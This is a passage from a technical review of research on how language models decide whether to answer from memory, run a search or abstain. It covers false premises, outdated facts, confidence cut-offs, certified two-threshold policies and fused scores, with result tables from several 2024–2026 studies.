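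The questions have faults too. Some refer to "the article" without identifying it, so no search could answer them, and some of the official answers are wrong. One gives the date a television series premiered as Sunday 18 November 2025, but that day was a Tuesday. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched and then abstained on 12% of the news questions, and faults like these probably explain some of those cases.

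The test apparently recorded Claude 3.5 Haiku searching on 64% of the news questions, and the model abstained after 79 of those 124 searches. In 31 of the 79 cases, its stated reason was that the date was in the future or fictional. The model seems to have mistaken recent events for unknowable ones, but the search results may never have reached the call that produced the final answer.

### Answering a false premise fluently

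A model's confidence can exceed the cut-off for answering even when the question rests on a false premise, so the model neither searches nor abstains. On the forum questions that Wagner tested, confidence differed little between questions with false premises and questions with sound ones, so a stricter cut-off would block answers to sound questions about as often as answers to flawed ones.

In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the eight models other than Hermes3-3B failed to question 32% of false premises without search and 36% with it. On the matched sound questions, search raised their accuracy from 54% to 66%. Search therefore helped with sound questions, such as one about a tiger's cubs, but slightly hurt with similar-looking questions that had false premises, such as one about a tiger's eggs. Much of the harm occurred in Llama-3.2-3B, another small model. Among the seven larger models,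 the share of false premises they failed to question rose only from 34% to 36%.

Hermes3-3B changed far more, questioning or declining 83% of the flawed questions without search but only 34% with it. Without search it got only 24% of the matched sound questions right, so it may have been declining many questions of both kinds rather than recognising bad premises. Search made it more willing to answer, which improved its results on the sound questions but made them much worse on the flawed ones.

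Sending doubtful questions to a search tool does not reliably correct mistakes, because few pages contradict a mistake directly. A biography of Einstein will say that he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, but it probably won't add that he never won the chemistry prize. The model has to notice the conflict itself. If it is looking for the year he won the chemistry prize, it may take 1921, the year of his physics prize, from the page and give that as its answer.

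### Skipping a search because a memory seems certain

Facts change after a model's training ends, and the model may remain just as confident about the old version. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether models check for such changes without a reminder. It uses 2,078 deaths of public figures and 751 departures from official posts that happened between February and June 2026, after all eight tested models had been trained.

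There were two kinds of question for each event. The direct question was whether the person was still alive or still in the post. The indirect one was a request for recommendations that didn't name the person. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026, and one indirect question was which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages. A model failed if it recommended Hoare.

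The researchers kept an indirect question for a given model only if the model had recommended the person in all three attempts without search. A system that measures confidence by the agreement among several answers, and searches only when confidence is low, would therefore have found full agreement about that person and skipped the search. Because the questions were selected this way, the failure rates don't apply to ordinary requests for recommendations.

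The table gives the share of correct responses about deaths when all the models used the same search tool. "Low" and "high" refer to reasoning effort.

| Model | Direct question, low (%) | Recommendation, low (%) | Recommendation, high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 26.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5 | 35.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

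The models could nearly always find out about a death when asked about it. When making recommendations, they often didn't search, although their instructions gave the date and their training cutoff and told them to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. Claude Opus 4.7 made no search for 68% of the recommendations at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it made at least two searches, it was right 79% of the time at low effort and 78% at high effort. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, the model had either not searched or searched only about other parts of the request in at least three quarters of the failures.

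Answer confidence is poorly suited to catching this error, because the doubtful fact never appears in the answer. A model can be right that Hoare was a leading British computer scientist with strong views on language design, while wrongly assuming, without saying so, that he is alive.

Higher reasoning effort helped here mainly by prompting more searches. On recommendations involving deaths, it reduced failures in which the model made no relevant search by 28.9 points on average and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. For o4-mini on unanswerable questions, extra effort only added expense. Making a model search more in general, whether through more reasoning or a different confidence cut-off, can therefore fix errors caused by outdated knowledge while wasting more searches on questions with no answer.

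In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence in outdated answers. They asked six models, each with 2 to 9 billion parameters, who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. An answer was outdated if someone new had taken the position since training and the model named a previous holder. With a cut-off at the 80th percentile of entropy, 55% of these outdated answers counted as confident. About 31% were more confident than the model's median correct answer.

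Confidence gave some warning of outdated answers. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented names, so a stricter cut-off would catch more of the outdated answers but also cause more needless searches. The evidence from some models is thin, though, with only 18 outdated answers of this kind from Qwen2.5-7B. Standard uncertainty scores were close to chance at telling whether a fact had changed since training, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54. This is less surprising given that the models also gave many wrong answers about facts that had not changed.

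A model's outdated memory can make a true premise look false. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) tested a GPT model that could choose whether to search. It never searched on simple factual questions and got them all right. On trending topics, its average coverage was 51%, compared with 72% for a GPT version that searched almost every time. When asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, the model with optional search answered that he was alive. The study describes the model as uncertain here, so misplaced confidence alone does not explain why it didn't search.

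### Why a search requires a new estimate

After a system searches, it has to decide whether to answer or abstain, and it cannot reuse its earlier confidence score. That score reflects the model's memory, while the answer may now come from the retrieved text.

In the earlier mayor example, a system that kept its low initial confidence would withhold the name even after finding it on the town's own list. Searching can also change the estimate of whether the question can be answered, for instance if the system finds a page showing that the town had no mayor that year.

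Asking the model for a fresh answer or abstention is not enough either, because text of any kind can make it more willing to answer. In 2024, Joren and colleagues compared how often three models abstained with and without retrieved text:

| Model | Abstained without text (%) | Abstained with text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 18.6 |

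Some of this fall is justified, since the text often contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that combine several facts. On MuSiQue, which consists of such questions, the text was insufficient in 55.4% of cases.

The opposite policy of abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would also lose many correct answers. The leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text. Sometimes they could answer without the text, and sometimes the text supplied one missing fact or clarified an ambiguous question. After a search, a system's decision to answer or abstain should therefore depend on both what the text supports and what the model can add to it.

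### Good signals that models don't act on

None of these studies looked inside a model to check whether it compares one score with a threshold, and some results suggest the models were doing something else. Phukan and colleagues selected questions about deaths and official posts in the same way, with unanimous recommendations in both cases. Yet every model skipped the search less often for questions about posts. At low effort and with the common search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the error on 91% of questions about people who had left their posts, but on only 26.5% of questions about people who had died. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to check facts that change routinely.

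The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. In the audit of commercial models, 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". Mistral Small searched on 34% of the questions with a cue and 2% of the rest. The rates for GPT-5 mini were 98% and 82%. These differences could arise even if the models had no estimate of their own knowledge.

A model may also have a good estimate and fail to act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool deliberately broken to return paragraphs about other questions. The agents whose judgements the researchers recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

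Stopping at that point would often have produced a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted, but when the researchers forced it to answer, it was right on 114. The initial instructions did not mention the limit of eight actions, so continuing was not obviously unreasonable. But stating the limit made the smaller models wait until the last action, and showing them a running count of useless results did not prompt them to stop. Software that removed the option to search after five useless results worked for every model.

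In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the first decision to search. They counted a question as needing a tool if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. On TruthfulQA, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did not search on 57% to 74% of the questions that needed it. Hidden-state probes could partly predict which questions needed a tool, and Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the models not acting on this internal signal.

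Their own follow-up test suggests a more even split. They forced two models to search whenever the probe indicated a need and blocked the search otherwise. On new questions from TruthfulQA, the share of wrong decisions fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a reduction of between a third and a half. The remaining errors came from the probe, because the models had to follow it exactly, so removing them would take a better signal.

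Even a perfect signal of this kind would indicate only need, since Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether searching corrected the answers.

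## Do separate estimators work better than a single score?

Most of the gates described so far use one score and one cut-off. Another design estimates two quantities, such as answer confidence and answerability, and answers only if each passes its own cut-off. Fusion uses a small trained model to combine several signals into one score with one cut-off, so a strong signal can make up for a weak one.

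### Two limits and how to certify them

Wagner compared these designs on the SelfAware questions, where confidence separates right answers from the rest but does not separate wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The models could only answer or abstain. Wagner required each policy to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and let through at most 50% of the model's wrong answers. Within these limits, a policy should maximize its coverage, the share of right answers it lets through.

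Wagner divided the questions into three parts. The first part served to train the scores and choose the cut-offs. Wagner then froze the policy, counted its errors on the second part and calculated an upper bound for each error rate. If a policy answers k of n unanswerable questions, the bound is the rate u at which a count of k or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

P(at most k of n | rate u) = 0.05

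For k = 0 this becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so a policy that answers none of 41 unanswerable questions has a bound of 7%. A policy is certified if both bounds are within their limits. Both bounds hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence. The third part measures coverage.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Policy | Right answers given (of 16) | Unanswerable questions answered (of 41) | Bound | Wrong answers given (of 18) | Bound |
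|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 5 | 0 | 7% | 1 | 24% |
| Answerability alone | 7 | 0 | 7% | 2 | 31% |
| Two thresholds | 12 | 0 | 7% | 3 | 38% |
| Fused score | 13 | 0 | 7% | 3 | 38% |

Coverage is 0.31 with confidence alone, 0.75 with two thresholds and 0.81 with the fused score, though the last two differ by only one question. Confidence alone does badly because only a very strict cut-off keeps out the unanswerable questions, and that cut-off also withholds most right answers. When a separate score removes the unanswerable questions, the confidence cut-off can be looser.

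The looser cut-off also lets through more wrong answers. Llama gets 42% of the answerable questions right, so for every 100 answerable questions, the two-threshold policy would give about 18 more right answers than confidence alone and about 6 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not if it does nine times as much.

### The other four models

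The table shows how many right answers each policy let through for all five models. An asterisk marks the policies that earned a certificate.

| Model | Right answers available | Confidence alone | Answerability alone | Two thresholds | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 1* | 4 | 5 | 7* |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 3* | 6* | 11 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 5* | 7* | 12* | 13* |
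| Qwen2.5-14B | 17 | 7 | 6* | 8* | 8 |

Two thresholds and fusion each let through 42 of the 60 right answers, compared with 19 for confidence alone. By this measure, using both signals helps, and the two ways of combining them work equally well.

The certificates are less favourable, since confidence alone earned three while the two-threshold policy and fusion earned two each. Wagner chose the cut-offs to let through as many right answers as the limits allowed, so a small chance variation in new questions was enough to break a limit. For Gemma, the two-threshold policy failed because it let through 7 of 22 wrong answers, one too many to pass.

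At 14 billion parameters, confidence alone failed because it answered 3 of 41 unanswerable questions. The fused score failed because it let through 9 of 23 wrong answers, and the limit was 7. Wagner says only the two-threshold policy earned a certificate at this size, but the published counts show that answerability alone earned one too, with two fewer right answers.

Wagner repeated the whole procedure 100 times for each of the four smaller models, dividing the questions differently each time. The two-threshold policy was certified in 68 repeats for Llama but in only 18 to 32 for the others. Certification was reliable, since on the test questions the certified policies never exceeded the limit on unanswerable questions and exceeded the limit on wrong answers at most once per model. Llama's coverage averaged 0.59 over the repeats, so the 0.75 in the main result was somewhat lucky. Wagner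 did not repeat the test for confidence alone, so the size of the two-threshold policy's advantage is uncertain.

### What a fused score gives up

In the results for Llama, the fused score has a separate bound for each kind of error, 7% for unanswerable questions and 38% for wrong answers. The same test works for any rule that either answers or abstains. These results contradict Wagner's claim that fusion cannot provide separate guarantees, though Wagner also says that fusion offers the highest coverage where it is certified.

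A fused score doesn't let an operator adjust the two error rates separately, because raising its cut-off changes both. With a two-threshold policy, an operator who wants fewer answers to unanswerable questions can raise the answerability cut-off and leave the other alone.

A fused score also doesn't show why a question was rejected. A score of 0.4 might mean that the question has no answer, or that it has one the model doesn't know. The difference doesn't matter if the system abstains in both cases, but a system with a search tool should search only in the second. The system could keep both inputs and check them whenever the fused score leads it to reject a question.

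### Using a probe to decide when to challenge a premise

The forum questions in CREPE give fewer clues in their wording than SelfAware's do. On these questions, Wagner tested a policy that may answer at most 15% of those with false premises. The policies for four of the five models were certified, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the policy answered 9% of both the sound questions and those with false premises, no better than choosing at random.

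A weak signal may be more useful for deciding when to look closely at a premise than for deciding when to refuse. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none of them used to train the probe. With an ordinary prompt, Llama never explicitly challenged a false premise. When instructed to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, objecting for instance that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

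Wagner then used the hidden-state probe to choose the prompt. Only the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most doubtful got the instruction to challenge.

| Policy | False premises challenged, Llama | Sound questions challenged, Llama | False premises challenged, Qwen2.5-7B | Sound questions challenged, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always look for false premises | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
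| Look in a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Look where the probe suggests | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The instruction alone made Qwen challenge sound questions slightly more often than flawed ones, so its ability to tell them apart came entirely from the probe. For Llama, the probe raised precision as usually defined (the share of challenges aimed at a false premise) from 56% to 75% on this balanced set. At the forum's own rate of false premises, about one in four, precision would rise from 30% to 50%. Both increases are smaller than the rough tripling that Wagner reports.

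A model can also challenge the right premise without correcting it properly. An automatic comparison with the dataset's corrections accepted only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. If the same share held when the probe chose the questions, Llama would properly correct about 22% of false premises. Some of the rejected corrections may have been right but worded differently.

### Combining confidence with the retrieved text

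Joren and colleagues tested a fused score for deciding whether to answer after a search. Let p be the model's own estimate that its answer is right, and let s be 1 if another model judges the retrieved text sufficient and 0 if not. A logistic regression learns the weights b₁ and b₂, and the system answers if

b₁p + b₂s ≥ t

This rule sets the confidence cut-off at t/b₁ when the text is insufficient and at (t − b₂)/b₁ when it is sufficient. With the invented values b₁ = 4, b₂ = 1 and t = 3.2, the system needs a confidence of 0.8 to answer from insufficient text but only 0.55 from sufficient text. The rule therefore keeps many of the right answers a model can give from insufficient text.

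Joren and colleagues compared the fused score with confidence alone when both answered the same share of questions. On HotpotQA, the fused score improved accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 27B when the model answered only the questions it was surest of, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the model answered about 70% of them. It did not improve Gemma's accuracy on MuSiQue, where the learned weight b₂ was zero. They suggest that Gemma got so few of these questions right (18.4%) that low confidence already flagged most of the errors.

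How sufficiency was judged may also have contributed. The judging model processed the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens, and the text counted as sufficient if any one piece was sufficient by itself. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, so a sufficient text would be labeled insufficient whenever those facts were in different pieces.

A yes-or-no label for sufficiency also leaves out the case where sources contradict each other. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains a logistic regression on one hidden layer to distinguish sufficient, insufficient and contradictory text. It reports better results than prompting and specialised retrieval systems across 16 models on its own benchmark. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) instead converts unresolved conflict between sources into a single uncertainty score, which determines whether the system answers, explains the disagreement or abstains. *BeliefRAG*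 (2026) keeps separate estimates of evidence quality, conflict and answerability, and updates them as the system searches.

### A final score and a marker during reasoning

Two signals that look different can measure the same thing. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model to state its confidence after answering and another to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable.

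For the final score, the reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

This is highest at p = q, so the best strategy is to state confidence honestly. After training, 3.2% of wrong answers had a stated confidence above 0.5, down from 88.5%.

A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and earned 0 with it. If q is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it, so using the marker is better when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. In effect, the marker is a cut-off on the same probability that the final score estimates.

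The marker has the advantage that it can appear before the model has settled on an answer, when a search could still change the rest of the reasoning. But when Guo and colleagues tested both signals as search triggers, each model finished an answer first and answered again after searching, so the test didn't use this advantage.

A small probe selected which markers should trigger a search. Together, the trained marker and the probe caught 88.2% of wrong answers on development questions, compared with 15.1% before training. These figures don't measure how many of those answers a search would correct. Neither the rewards nor the probe's training labels depended on what a search would find.

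The stated score triggered searches on 48.1% of questions and gave a final accuracy of 41.6% across five datasets, while the marker triggered searches on 61.4% and gave 40.9%. Accuracy was 28.4% with constant searching and 25.9% with no searching. However, the published comparison does not include results for the trained models when they always or never search.

The choice of when to search cannot plausibly explain the whole improvement. On Natural Questions, the version with the final score searched for 25.0% of questions and got 52.4% right, compared with 29.2% for never searching. For searching alone to produce that difference, 93% of the searches would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one, yet always searching lowered accuracy to 25.4%.

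### Labelling what the model knows and what the search supplies

A designer can also keep the two sources of knowledge apart when preparing the training data. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) labels each question separately for whether the model usually answers it correctly without any passages, judged from repeated attempts, and whether the retrieved passages contain the right answer, judged by GPT-4o. It then trains the model on about 10,000 pairs of better and worse replies, in which "I don't know" is the better reply only if both sources lack the answer.

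They also trained versions that used only one of the labels. The table shows the results for a model based on Llama-2-7B. The overall score counts right answers and justified abstentions.

| Labels used | Overall score | Right answers when at least one source suffices | Abstentions when neither suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Retrieved text only | 58.9% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
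| Memory only | 45.8% | 32.6% | 71.1% |

Using only the memory label teaches the model to abstain on questions that the passages would answer. This is a serious mistake on Natural Questions, where such questions made up 59% of the test set. Using only the label for the retrieved text teaches the model to abstain on questions it could answer from memory, though this effect is smaller.

Before this training, the model never abstained, and it correctly answered 70.2% of the questions for which at least one source sufficed. Learning to abstain lowered that figure by 6.5 points. After training, about 38% of the model's abstentions were on questions that one of the sources could have answered.

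These results support separate labels more than separate estimates. The finished model replies with an answer or "I don't know", without reporting which source it lacks. During training, Sun and colleagues also had it predict which of the four combinations of labels applied, but leaving out this task lowered the overall score by only one point.

A later test raises doubts about how well the method works with other models and data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline with Qwen3-8B in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*. Their version never abstained when the supporting passages were missing. When the passages were present, it answered 33.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 66.1% for a model trained only to answer. Li and colleagues count every answer without supporting text as an error, while Sun and colleagues want the model to answer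 if it remembers the fact. But Qwen3-8B cannot have remembered every answer, so it should have abstained on some of the questions with missing passages under either standard.

### Identifying the cause of uncertainty

Systems could also estimate why they are uncertain and choose an action to match. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes separating missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge. Few texts name the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, so a model should search for the name. Many texts name Chelsea's coach, but the name differs depending on the year. Dey and colleagues suggest that a model should reason longer in such cases to work out which coach is the most recent.

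One proposal would use two probes, one trained to predict how often a fact appears in the model's training data and the other to predict how evenly its competing versions are spread. The preliminary results don't test this idea, because they come from using one uncertainty score at a time to decide when Llama 2 should search on Natural Questions. That improved accuracy by 2.1 to 3.3 points over always searching. The proposal's Chelsea example is also weak, because the model needs to search there too if the club has changed its coach since training.

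*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify the cause of their uncertainty. In each of the 650 test cases, the cause was missing documents, an ambiguous question or a problem too hard for the model. The appropriate responses were, respectively, to search, to ask the user or to reason step by step. Six models chose correctly in 41% to 55% of cases. Always asking the user would have been correct in 38%.

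Most models leaned towards asking the user to clarify. Llama-3-70B recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 12% of the cases with missing documents. If a user clearly asked for yoga classes in New York and the document covered classes in London, a model might ask whether the user meant London.

Liu and colleagues improved these results by having the model first write a follow-up question. If that question has one factual answer, the model should search. If several answers would be reasonable, as with "Which city are you in?", it should ask the user. If the follow-up only rephrases the original question, the model should reason further. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing how to respond rose from 49% to 61%.

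Reducing many answers to one number may discard some information about why the answers disagree. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, sampled ten answers to each question and showed all of them to the model, which then chose whether to answer, abstain or ask for clarification. If some answers begin "in the US" and others "in Canada", they indicate that the question is ambiguous, which a low rate of agreement alone would not.

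The ten answers helped models find questions they were likely to get wrong. Qwen3-14B's ordinary answers were right for 68.5% of the questions it chose to answer, 16.5% of those it chose to clarify and 12.2% of those on which it abstained. Without the ten answers, the figures were 45.2%, 18.6% and 19.6%.

Models were much worse at separating ambiguity from ignorance. Across six models, 55% to 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, but so were 52% to 55% of those they answered directly. When the ten answers differed because the model was guessing, it sometimes explained the differences with an invented ambiguity, for example by citing film adaptations that don't exist. Baan and colleagues left searching to future work.

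### What separate estimates cost

The designs differ in the labels they need for training and in the computation they add to each question:

| Design | Labels | Extra computation per question |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner: two thresholds | Whether each answer is right and each question answerable | Very little: the probe reads activations the model has already computed |
| Joren and colleagues: confidence and sufficiency | Whether each answer is right | For open models, 20 sampled answers, 5 self-checks and a sufficiency check |
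| Sun and colleagues: *Divide-Then-Align* | Whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it | None |
| Baan and colleagues: ten answers in the prompt | None | 10 sampled answers and a longer prompt |

Labels for what a model knows apply only to that model, and labels for retrieved text apply only to the search tool that retrieved it, so replacing either one requires new labels. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), which separately estimates whether to believe a model's memory and whether to believe the retrieved text, recorded results for about 69,000 question-text pairs for each of four models.

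Choosing each additional cut-off also takes data, and cut-offs chosen from small samples are unstable. For Gemma, Wagner's two-threshold policy let through 75% of right answers when the limit on wrong answers was 20%, but only 62% when the limit was 50%. A looser limit should allow at least as many right answers, so the drop comes from noise in choosing the cut-offs.

Strict guarantees require even more data. With 18 wrong answers in the certification part, a policy that lets none through still has an upper bound of 15% on the share let through, so no policy could be certified for a 10% limit. With 50 wrong answers, a policy could let through five and still meet a 20% limit. But a policy whose true rate was 10% would fail about 38% of such tests by letting through more than five.

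An estimator may learn to detect only the kind of failure in its training data. Li and colleagues trained a model on three versions of each question: one with the supporting passages, one with both supporting and misleading passages, and one with only misleading passages. The model learned to abstain every time a keyword search had missed the supporting passages, with no clear loss of accuracy on the other questions. It did almost as well when a different kind of search had missed them. But when the text contained only one of the passages it needed, it still answered 83% of the time. Real searches often return partial evidence, so a system that always abstains when the search finds no supporting passages could still give many unsupported answers.

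### Tests with all three actions

Few tests let a system answer from memory, search or abstain on a mix of questions that calls for all three. Wagner's policies never search. The tests by Joren and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues start after the search. Liu and colleagues leave out abstaining, and Baan and colleagues leave out searching.

The tests that include all three actions do not compare separate estimators with a single score. In the over-searching study described earlier, the models chose their own actions, so it did not compare estimation methods. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) gives an agent a Wikipedia search tool and, in one condition, tells it to abstain when it lacks the knowledge, ask for missing details and point out false premises. It varies the agent's memory and instructions, not its estimates. The pilot by Lee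 and colleagues used confidence to choose among the three actions and did worse than always searching, but search almost always supplied the answer in their data.

A direct comparison would test a single score, separate thresholds and a fused score on the same questions, including some unanswerable ones. It would run each question several times with and without search to measure the gain from searching, then compare the designs' average utility under several penalties for errors and searches. Estimating confidence and answerability separately could already help by preventing searches for answers that don't exist. Estimating the search gain separately would probably add much less for now, because the pre-search predictors that Ning and colleagues tested did little better than assuming the same gain for every question.
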